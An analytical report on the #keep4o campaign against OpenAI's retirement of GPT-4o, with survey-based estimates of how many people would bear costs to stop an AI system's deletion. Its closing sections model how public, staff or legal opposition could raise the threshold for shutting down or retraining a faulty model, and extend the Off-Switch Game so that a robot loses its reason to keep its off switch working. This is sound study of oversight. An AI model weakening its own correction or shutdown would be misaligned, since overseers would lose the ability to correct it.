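OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users without warning. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), OpenAI brought the model back in less than 24 hours, but only for paying customers. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

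The next dispute was about OpenAI switching models during conversations. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Later that month, users noticed that their chats with GPT-4o were switching models partway through, and on 27 September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that this could happen when a conversation turned emotional. Users could still select GPT-4o, but another model might answer in the conversations that attached users cared about most.

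According to the campaign's press release, Altman admitted in October that the rerouting had been too restrictive, and said in a livestream later that month that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision.

Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API. This version had let developers use the same updated GPT-4o as ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of it, so the GPT-4o that remained in the API was an older one. The difference mattered a great deal to some users. One wrote in *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that removing this version would "erase someone who has become someone to someone."

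The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI planned to remove the oldest API version of GPT-4o on 23 October. A long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that the company publish the weights of models it no longer develops, without the training data or methods, which he compared to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. He also complained that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

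### Why OpenAI gave way only once

OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement announcement that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By January, it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' tone. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Both reasons are plausible. Better replacements reduce what users lose, and fewer users means fewer people to defend a model. But OpenAI had helped reduce GPT-4o's use by making GPT-5 the default, limiting GPT-4o to paying customers, and rerouting some of the conversations people chose it for. This is why the campaign calls the 0.1% figure a "manufactured statistic".

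The amount of protest does not explain why the company restored GPT-4o in August 2025 but retired it in February 2026. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement. The hashtag was new in August, though, so the count may miss many early complaints.

OpenAI may also have wanted to retire GPT-4o for safety or legal reasons. razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, links the company's firmness to a wish to reduce risks and mentions lawsuits. In August 2025, OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The January announcement did not mention safety as a reason for the retirement, so it is hard to say how much safety mattered in the decision.

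I think the main difference was that OpenAI had more to lose by giving in the second time. In August, it could calm its paying customers by restoring a model it had been running the day before, without committing to keep it. A second reversal would have suggested that it could never retire GPT-4o. The first concession also gave users six months to get used to other models.

### Lost choice and the language of rights

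Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest by collecting every English-language post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts, which came from 381 accounts, and marked the themes.

About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by describing it as a friend or mourning its "soul". About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model. About 6% expressed both, and 59% fitted none of the researchers' categories. Each account wrote nearly four posts on average, so these percentages don't measure the share of protesters who felt attached.

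Lai also asked why private grief or annoyance turned into collective protest. Lai used lists of words and phrases to identify posts that mentioned losing a choice and posts that used the language of rights, such as consent or fair treatment. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. It appeared in 16 of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Mentions of lost choice had no clear link to the language of grief and friendship.

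Lai suggests that when people feel someone has taken away a freedom, they push back to regain it. If so, part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model, and the company could have avoided some of it by giving notice or keeping GPT-4o as an option. But the link may be partly a product of the method. Complaining that a company "forced" a change is already close to talking about consent, even though the two word lists did not overlap.

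The campaign's press release cites Lai's results as proof that a user whose choice is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show that, because it compares only posts that already carried the protest's hashtag and has no data on users who stayed silent.

### Eight months of posts

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

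| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history in work, study or daily life | 11% |

Attachment comes first here too, but it is far from the only reason. The reasons also overlapped, with 63% of posts that mentioned personal help and shared history also mentioning trust or a relationship. Even users may therefore find it hard to tell their attachment (*a*) from their use (*u*).

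About half of the classified posts contained a demand. The most common, in 46% of these posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. The next was to restore or keep access to GPT-4o (42%), followed by demands to stop changing how the model behaved, for instance by rerouting chats (21%), and to give users more control over which model they used (20%). Only 1% of these posts included a demand for compensation.

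Only 976 posts, or 4% of those with a demand, contained requests for long-term preservation or independent use, including release of the weights. Most protesters wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o, so a promise to store it safely would have given them little of what they asked for. Releasing the weights would have given them more, but OpenAI could not then have withdrawn the model again.

These figures show little clear concern for the model's own welfare. Wu's "rights and welfare" category appears in 12% of posts with a demand, but it covers the rights of humans as well as AI. Some people who asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running may have worried about harming it without saying so, but explicit calls to protect the AI for its own sake were probably a small part of the campaign.

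The AI's classification needs more checking. So far, Wu has compared it with a human's only for the reasons, using one person and 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good. Neither Wu's sample nor Lai's includes the many users who never posted about GPT-4o, so both are much better evidence of why people protested than of how many people cared.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Protesters often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 conversations that a clinical psychologist had scripted about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

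| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that someone was in danger, while GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice. In one script, where the user was a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

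Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. This is a guess, and users were not as devoted to o4-mini, whose empathy scores varied even more. Keeman and Keeman respond that few ordinary users ever chatted with o4-mini.

The study doesn't show that the protesters were imagining the difference. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, whereas paying users were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and its successors. The GPT-4o in the test may not have been the version people knew from ChatGPT, and it had no memory of earlier conversations with the user. Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring system, and no human experts checked the scores. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a more empathetic successor would have ended the protest. They also suggest that some vulnerable users were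 fighting to keep a model that was less likely to detect when they were in danger.

### Replika and Soulmate

Two companion apps had already shown how strongly people can react when a company changes or closes an AI system. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. According to research that Lai reviews, many users experienced the change as the death of their companion, even though Replika kept running and they kept their accounts. They felt betrayed and began to argue about whether the company had the right to do this. By the definitions used here the change was only a restriction, but it caused grief much like that of a shutdown. So telling users that a system will not be deleted may do little to prevent resistance if the company also plans to change its character.

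Soulmate shut down completely. Jaime Banks (2024) found that users spoke of the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, and that how they coped depended on what they thought their companion was. Lai recounts that some users believed their companion's personality could move and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others saw the companion as inseparable from the app and mourned it.

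Lai uses this difference to explain why GPT-4o's users protested. Many believed their companion existed only in that model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Since these users could not take their companions elsewhere, they could only try to persuade OpenAI to keep the model. Wu's figures fit this account, because only 2% of the posts were mainly about switching to something else. But people who were content to switch had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so they may be missing from the sample.

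If Lai is right, companies could reduce resistance by letting users keep more of what they had with an old model. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI has done something similar to the last of these by adding warmth to newer models, although users get a similar character instead of the same one.

### What the protesters gave up

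Most of the campaign's actions, such as signing petitions, took little effort. The main petition had 21,900 signatures in mid-February 2026, according to Government Technology, and soon passed 22,000. Smaller petitions had narrower aims. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, reported 1,234 signatures for releasing the weights. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* had 1,196, and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition against rerouting, had 513.

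| What people did | How many | What it cost each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the main petition | About 22,000 people | A minute or so |
| Posted under #keep4o | 6,270 accounts, about 10 posts each | Time and public exposure |
| Wrote a testimonial for the campaign's archive | About 1,070 testimonials | Time and some privacy |
| Answered the campaign's survey | 604 people | Some minutes |
| Built a substitute for GPT-4o | Unknown | Effort, and perhaps money |
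| Cancelled a subscription | Unknown | Access to ChatGPT's paid features |

For many users, public exposure may have been the greatest sacrifice. According to the press release, users filmed themselves in tears and sent handwritten letters to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Some OpenAI staff mocked the users. One employee, known online as roon, wrote that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon", and another invited people to a "funeral" for it on a beach. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 13% objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted or delusional.

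The campaign planned a mass cancellation of subscriptions for 13 February, the day GPT-4o was retired, but no one appears to have published a count. Cancelling is also an odd measure of sacrifice because it saves the user money. The user does lose the rest of the service, but that is worth less to someone who subscribed mainly for GPT-4o.

A better measure would be how many people kept paying just to use GPT-4o. When OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, it put a price on access, much like the take-it-or-leave-it offers economists use. Some users surely paid only for GPT-4o, but a subscription included many other things, and OpenAI has not released figures that would separate these users from other subscribers.

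Others put effort into making their own replacements before the model disappeared, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported. Many users couldn't do this. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI for affordable prices for individuals and a simple interface for people who can't code.

These counts don't show that anyone gave up a job or a month's income for GPT-4o. No one offered the campaigners such a trade, so we can't tell from the campaign how many would have taken it.

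### How many users is that?

OpenAI did not say which users its 0.1% figure was based on. The campaign believes it counted all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o because they did not pay. If so, about 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day, which is similar to the "hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers" mentioned in the press release.

The 22,000 signatures would then equal about 3% of GPT-4o's remaining daily users, and the 6,270 accounts that posted would equal less than 1%. There was about one signature for every 36,000 ChatGPT users. These figures are rough. The petition had been collecting names since 2025, and some signers may have stopped using GPT-4o or never used it. If OpenAI counted only the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, GPT-4o would have had fewer daily users and the protesters' share would be larger.

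The campaign is right that 0.1% understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, to use an invented figure, that 0.1% would be 2% of paying users. This is still a small minority, and most of those users do not seem to have signed anything.

A small group can still reach a large audience. The posts in Wu's sample had drawn 58 million views by the time of the study, an average of more than 9,000 per account. Other users have copied the tactic. In July 2026, someone started *Save ChatGPT o3* (2026), a petition to keep a different OpenAI model, with a goal of 10,000 signatures.

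### A petition on welfare grounds

In October 2026, campaigners launched a petition about the treatment of AI systems that most of them had probably never used. It came after a user of GitHub, a code-sharing website, built what they called an "AI torture chamber". *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how the project ran small, freely available models while a signal pushed them towards the language of pain. The technique came from a research paper that did not claim that models consciously feel pain. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the paper, condemned the project as "gratuitously cruel".

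Koebler (2026), in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, quotes a call on X to "mass report" the project to GitHub so that the site would remove it. Some people reportedly sent its creator death threats. Reporting a web page takes a minute, but a death threat can seriously harm someone else even when the sender gives up almost nothing.

The petition, *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*, asks American lawmakers, AI companies and others to set rules. Its organisers want companies to stop selling entertainment based on cruelty to AI, and want oversight of experiments that might cause AI systems distress. They argue that precaution makes sense while scientists are unsure whether AI can suffer. They also argue that cruelty to machines could make people crueller to each other, which would give even people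 who think AI feels nothing a reason to sign.

That second argument has some appeal even to sceptics. In *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, Hawking (2026) dismisses the idea that the models were in pain, but says he would be suspicious of anyone who spent their free time "torturing" them. Many participants in the AI Harm Game refused to hurt a chatbot they did not believe could suffer.

No outlet appears to have reported how many people signed the welfare petition, so its support can't be compared with the 22,000 signatures for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's defenders wanted a particular model to keep running, mostly because of what it meant to them or did for them. The welfare petition asks for AI systems to have a working way to end an abusive conversation, not for any model to be kept running. The people who reported the project to GitHub wanted it taken down, and someone who believes that an AI system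 is suffering may want it switched off.

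## An estimate of how many people would bear how much

People who care about an AI system may want it kept running or may want it switched off, so public resistance can only be estimated for a specific act. This estimate is for deletion by the company that runs the system. Let q(c) be the share of people who would bear a cost of at least c to stop the deletion. These are the people who satisfy the rule p × h + a + u > c, so q(c) cannot rise as c increases.

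No one appears to have published a measurement of q(c) for an AI system at any known price above five cents, so the figures below are this report's own calculations, made by correcting results from similar situations. They include a low and a high value wherever the evidence supports both.

### Results at each level of cost

| Cost | AI systems | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 43% say society should protect AI that can feel; 27% of a campus sample call it immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI; 30% left a pleading Nao robot on, and 2% a silent one | 63% of California voters backed a ban on eggs from caged hens |
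| Cents | People refused five cents in 40% to 53% of rounds to spare a pleading chatbot | No close match |
| Serious money | No data | 54% refused €10 to save a mouse, and 27% refused €50 |
| Danger | No usable figures | About 40% said they would save their own dog over a foreign tourist |

The 43% comes from Dreksler and colleagues, the Nao figures from Horstmann and colleagues, and the chatbot figures from *Reluctance to Harm AI* and *Moral Concern for AI*.

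More people turned down five cents to spare a chatbot (53%) than left the Nao robot on (30%), even though leaving Nao on cost them nothing. This is probably because making a chatbot describe its pain feels worse than switching off a robot. The share of people who would spare a system that pleads not to be deleted can therefore be put at 30% as a cautious starting point, or 53% as a generous one.

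### From stated to real payments

Economists have often compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 such studies. On average, the stated amounts were almost twice the real ones, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also found a factor of two, using 87 studies.

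A few extreme results pull these averages up. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the ratio of stated to actual payments averaged 2.60 across 83 comparisons, in line with List and Gallet's earlier review, but the median was only 1.35 and the highest was 25. Their model also predicts that the gap grows with the amount stated. Under that model, someone who says they would pay $10 would actually pay about $10, but someone who says $32.50 would pay only half of it.

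The mouse experiment and the AI Harm Game measured what people would accept rather than what they would pay. List and Gallet found more hypothetical bias in questions about what people would accept, but Murphy and colleagues traced that result to two extreme values from a single study. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, reviewed 86 comparisons and found that most had either no bias or less than is usual in questions about what people would pay. In their own experiment, people asked for about the same amount to give up a container of honey whether the offer was real or hypothetical.

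Espín and Jorrat (2025) likewise found no significant difference between real and hypothetical giving in an online study of 1,195 people with £1 at stake. A survey asking how much money people would take to let a company delete a chatbot might therefore be fairly accurate, at least for small sums.

These ratios mostly compare sums of money, whereas q(c) is a share of people. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) found in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* that the odds of someone agreeing to pay were 2.37 times as high when the payment was hypothetical as when it was real. Many of the surveys and real sales they compared also differed in other ways.

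We can apply this to the 36% of Americans who said they would consider demonstrating on behalf of sentient AIs. The odds are 36 to 64, or 0.56. Dividing by 2.37 gives odds of 0.24, or 19% of people. That still seems far too high, because saying you would consider something commits you to very little.

Opinions given without a price can't be properly corrected. For lack of a better method, the low estimate for a system that many experts call sentient applies the 2.37 correction to the 27% from the campus sample, which gives about 14%. The high estimate uses the 43% uncorrected.

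### From online samples to the public

*Reluctance to Harm AI* recruited its participants on Prolific, whose users show less concern for AI than other Americans do, so the 40% may be too low. Results from between 2021 and 2026 may also not match American opinion now. Some measures of moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 fewer people than in 2021 thought that sentient AIs deserved respect or legal rights. No one has measured how much the choice of sample or the shift in opinion changes behaviour, so the estimate does not adjust for either.

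### From one's own choice to a company's decision

Participants in the AI Harm Game knew that refusing would spare the chatbot. But someone who opposes a company's decision to delete a model has to take action, usually with little chance of preventing the deletion.

The mouse experiment suggests an upper limit on how many people would give up money even if doing so changed nothing. When people decided in groups of eight, 17.9% of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused €10. That is a third of the 54% who refused when deciding alone.

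The GPT-4o campaign suggests a lower limit of about 3%, if the main petition's 22,000 signers came from the model's 800,000 daily users. Change.org's page *4o* lists slightly more supporters, 23,689. If the model had only about 100,000 daily users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests, nearly a quarter signed, which is still between 3% and a third.

This correction does not apply to an engineer who is told to delete the system herself, because her refusal could directly prevent or delay the deletion. But people often follow instructions. All 38 people told to erase the iCat robot's memory did so.

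### From a pleading robot to an ordinary service

An ordinary chatbot does not plead when its company retires it, so the estimate bases its starting share for a current chatbot, 2%, on how many people left Nao on when it stayed silent. Only one person in 42 did, and the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. People were about 15 times as likely to leave Nao on when it objected, but that ratio is very uncertain because so few people left the silent robot on.

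Switching Nao off was also reversible. People might resist deletion more strongly, although a chatbot they use as a tool may matter less to them than a robot in the same room.

Less is known about how much cost people would bear to protect a system that experts call sentient. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites earlier research in which people showed more concern for AI when researchers emphasised its capacity for experiences. But reading a description in an experiment is different from hearing experts disagree about a product you use every day.

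### How fast support falls as the price rises

If refusals halved with every fivefold increase in the payment, as they did for the mice, 27% of the people who refused five cents would also refuse $1, and 1.9% would refuse $500.

Research on charity suggests a much steeper fall. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) combined 151 estimates from 33 experimental studies. On average, a 1% rise in the cost of giving reduced donations by about 1.25%. At that rate, 2.4% of those who refused five cents would refuse $1, and one in 100,000 would refuse $500.

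Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the prices anyone has tested. The charity figure also measures the total amount given, not the number of givers. Here it is a pessimistic guess about how much of people's concern would remain at a higher price.

### The ranges

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

**q(c) = starting share × share remaining at that price × share who would oppose a company**

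For a system that pleads, the high estimate at $1 is 53% × 0.27 × 0.33, or about 5%. The low estimate is 30% × 0.024 × 0.03, or about 0.02%. The table shows the ranges for all three situations and whether each is based on data, judgement or both.

| Situation | Sign a petition | Give up $1 | Give up $500 | Accept danger to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A current chatbot that does not object | 0.003% to 0.7% (mostly data) | 0.001% to 0.2% (part data) | 0% to 0.01% (judgement) | 0% to 0.003% (judgement) |
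| A system that pleads | 1% to 18% (part data) | 0.02% to 5% (part data) | 0% to 0.3% (judgement) | 0% to 0.1% (judgement) |
| A system that many experts call sentient | 0.4% to 14% (part data) | 0.01% to 14% (judgement) | 0% to 1% (judgement) | 0% to 0.3% (judgement) |

Zeros in the table mean a share too small to estimate, not that nobody would act.

The formula predicts that at least 0.06% of users would sign a petition for a current chatbot, but the GPT-4o petition got 22,000 signatures from about 800 million ChatGPT users, or 0.003%, so the table uses that figure as the low end. Most ChatGPT users had probably never heard of the petition, and many had never used GPT-4o. The other two rows could be too high for the same reason, so they apply only to people who have heard the plea or know what the experts think.

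The high estimates for a system that experts call sentient assume that people who want to protect it value it as much as participants in Bonn valued a mouse. Almost all of them would then give up $1 to protect it, and about 10% would give up $500. The low estimates assume that support falls as steeply as donations do as the cost rises.

The last column assumes that at most a third of the people who would give up $500 would accept danger to someone. That share could be too low, because some people may care less about a small risk to strangers than about their own $500. The answers about dogs and tourists also suggest it may be too low.

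OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If all of them knew that a current chatbot was going to be deleted, between 36,000 and about 8 million would sign a petition to save it. If the chatbot pleaded with every user, between 240,000 and 60 million would give up $1, and up to 3.6 million would give up $500.

A reasonable single guess is that 0.3% of OpenAI's users, or about 4 million people, would bear a $1 cost to protect a pleading system. This is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Germany, but OpenAI's users live all over the world.

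### Which inputs matter most

The next table compares how much the uncertain inputs change the result for a system that pleads. A factor of 11 means that the high value gives a result 11 times as large as the low value.

| Input | Effect at $1 | Effect at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast support falls with price | 12 times | 1,900 times |
| How many people would oppose a company | 11 times | 11 times |
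| The starting share, 30% or 53% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

Whether a system pleads changes the estimate by a factor of about 15 at any price. Hypothetical bias, which economists have studied in great detail, changes it by only a factor of about two. Price matters far more at high costs, and researchers could measure its effect with ordinary experiments.

### Why a small group can matter more than the average

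If each of 1.2 billion users would pay one cent to save a model, their total willingness to pay would be $12 million, but none of them would spend even a minute writing to the company. If instead 12,000 users would each pay $1,000 and everyone else would pay nothing, the total and the average would be the same, but this group could hire lawyers, run a campaign for months and turn up at the company's offices.

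GPT-4o's defenders were closer to the second case. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample published an average of 257 posts a day, not counting replies or reposts. A company can face sustained opposition even if most of its users don't care.

Ordinary surveys are bad at finding such people. If 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, as OpenAI said, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. If one in five of them would give up $500 to save the model, that would be 0.02% of all users. With today's 1.2 billion users, that share would be 240,000 people, even if nobody else would pay anything. This is twice the table's highest estimate for a current chatbot at $500, because that estimate makes no separate allowance for attached users.

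Typical payments also reveal little about the most committed users. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people would pay each month for help from AI agents was $8.99 for work and only $2 for mental health and emotional support. These medians don't show how many people would pay $200.

In the same survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. Concern for AI could follow a similar pattern. If so, surveys that identify people sympathetic to AI may not identify who would make a large sacrifice for it.

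Intense support doesn't guarantee success, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the campaign. A company may also face equally determined opponents, such as families who believe a model harmed a relative. But when most people are indifferent, the company may hear only from the few who act.

### The missing experiment

A better estimate needs an experiment in which people can prevent a real deletion. Researchers could have each participant chat with a small AI model for two weeks, then train a personal copy on those conversations. Its weights would exist nowhere else. The researchers would delete the copy at the end by default, but promise to store it for ten years if the participant chose to save it. The surplus mice in Bonn also survived only if someone chose to save them.

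Half the participants would be offered money to delete the copy themselves. The others would learn that the researchers were about to delete it. They could pay to stop the deletion, using money they had received at the start. Comparing the groups would help show how much less people do when they have to oppose someone else's decision. A further group could be told that their payment had only a small chance of working, which is closer to the position of someone signing a petition.

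The price would rise from five cents to $1, $5, $25, $100 and $500. Participants would make a choice at every price, and the researchers would carry out one of these choices at random. To save money, they could do this for only one participant in 50. With 2,000 participants, the payments would then total about $4,200 on average, even if everyone took the money at every price. But people may treat a one-in-50 chance of $500 as worth only $10, so a smaller group should make a choice at a single price, knowing it will be carried out.

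The model would not mention its deletion to some participants and would plead with others. A third group would read real statements by experts who think such systems may be sentient. Within each group, the researchers would tell some people that a backup existed, to separate concern about deletion from concern about switching the system off.

Researchers can't ethically put anyone in danger, but they could make saving the model carry a real risk to someone else's welfare. For example, if a participant saved the model, there could be a stated chance of 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% that the researchers would cancel a donation for a patient's operation. This would show how much risk to another person participants accept before they stop choosing to save the model. The test would still be much milder than a choice about a system that might kill someone.

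For more serious dangers, the researchers would have to rely on hypothetical questions. They could ask the same questions about the real choices and use the difference between what people said and what they did to correct the hypothetical answers. Crane reports that asking people how certain they are of their answers reduced hypothetical bias by 99%, stressing that their answers matter reduced it by 95%, and warning them that they tend to exaggerate reduced it by 41%.

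A modest experiment would tell us a good deal about how fast support falls as the amount of money rises. Suppose 500 people each chose whether to accept $1 to delete a pleading AI system, and 53% would have refused five cents. About 73 people would refuse the dollar if support falls as slowly as it did for mice, but only about six would if it falls as fast as donations do.

Rare but intense commitment is harder to measure. If none of 1,000 people refused $500, the true share who would refuse it could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3.6 million ChatGPT users. The researchers would therefore also need to recruit several hundred people who had used the same companion or model every day for months, and offer them money to let it be deleted.

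## How public opposition could weaken the correction of AI systems

Companies regularly retrain, restrict or replace their AI models after finding faults, such as flattering users or missing signs of a crisis. These decisions usually take weeks or months, which gives people who like the model as it is time to organise. Whether they can keep a faulty model running depends partly on how much their opposition hurts the company, compared with the harm the model might do.

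### The operator's rule

An operator who simply weighs costs against benefits should shut down or retrain a system when

**d × L > V + R**

Here *d* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* is the loss if it is, *V* is the value the operator gives up by acting, and *R* is the cost of public opposition in money, delay, votes or legal risk. The operator should therefore act once *d* rises above a threshold:

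**d\* = (V + R) / L**

Suppose a system would cause a loss of 1,000 if it were dangerous, and shutting it down would give up 10 in value. Without public opposition, the operator would shut it down if the chance of danger were above 1%. If opposition adds a loss of 20 for the operator, that threshold rises to 3%. A system with a 2% chance of being dangerous would then stay on, even though its expected harm (20) is twice the value of running it (10).

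Lost subscription revenue alone may not matter much when the possible damage is enormous. If 240,000 subscribers each cancelled a $20 monthly plan for a year, the company would lose about $58 million. That loss would add 0.6 percentage points to the threshold for a system that could do $10 billion of damage, but about 12 points for one that could do $500 million. Customers are therefore more likely to save a model with moderate faults, such as encouraging unhealthy dependence, than one that might cause a disaster.

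This assumes that the company would pay for all the damage. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the loss of 1,000, its threshold would be 10% without opposition and 30% with it. Weak liability therefore makes a company more sensitive to protest, because the company bears the costs of the protest while other people bear most of the danger.

The rule also leaves out the system's own interests. If the system can suffer, harm to it belongs on the right-hand side even if nobody protests. The rule also omits the option of gathering more information before deciding. Suppose a week's pause for testing loses 1 unit of value, adds 2 units of loss through public opposition, and would reveal any dangerous fault before it did harm. The pause is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches about 0.3%, far below the threshold for a permanent shutdown.

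Finally, *R* is a forecast, because the operator has to decide before most of the protest happens. An operator who fears protest could therefore keep a faulty model running even if few users would have objected.

### The off-switch game has no public in it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the shutdown decision as a game between one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to serve the human's interests, but it is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

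Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human stops the action only if it is bad, the average is 6, so the robot does best by not disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and strictly better when the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

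They leave "adding a second human" to future work. A simple way to include the public is to suppose that the human recognises the bad action but, half the time, doesn't press the switch because she fears protest. The value of waiting then falls from 6 to 4. If fear of protest always stops her, it falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and the robot no longer gains anything by keeping the switch working, because it can't infer from an unpressed switch that the action is good.

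Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They also model a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Public pressure differs because it pushes the operator in one direction, and it can do so when a great deal is at stake.

On another reading of the extended game, an operator who cares about losing customers may be rational to leave the switch unpressed, and a robot that serves her interests has every reason to defer to her. The theorem then still holds, but other people bear the danger. Companies don't build today's chatbots on this model, so the calculation illustrates a possible side effect of public pressure but doesn't predict one.

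### How opposition reaches the operator

Public opposition can weaken the correction of AI systems most quickly when it comes from customers. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within a day of the first protests, although it did not give in six months later.

Staff can resist correction more directly because they carry it out. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he publicly claimed that its chatbot had become sentient, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question*. A large company can do without one dissenter, but several engineers who know a system well could delay its retraining by refusing to work on it. Dreksler and colleagues' survey of AI researchers suggests that such objectors might not be alone. Staff can also push for correction by refusing to keep working on a model they think is dangerous.

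A court order differs from both because the operator can't just choose to ignore it and accept the consequences. While the order lasts, *R* is in practice so large that no realistic *d* justifies a shutdown. Legislatures can impose the same constraint on every company at once, much as California's egg laws bound every producer.

This legal route worries Yoshua Bengio. He told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down," as Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive*.

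### Would legal rights rule out an off switch?

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that Bengio's conclusion doesn't follow. They consider future AI systems that the law treats as natural persons, as it does humans. Companies are legal persons too, but the state can dissolve them, so an AI with only a company's legal status would pose no new problem.

If an AI were a natural person, it would plausibly have a right to continue existing. Alexander and Simon argue that deleting it would infringe this right, but that suspending it while saving its weights and current state would not. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, and courts already let governments restrict people's liberty through quarantine and involuntary commitment. Courts weighing competing rights also look for the least restrictive measure that will work, which favours suspension over deletion.

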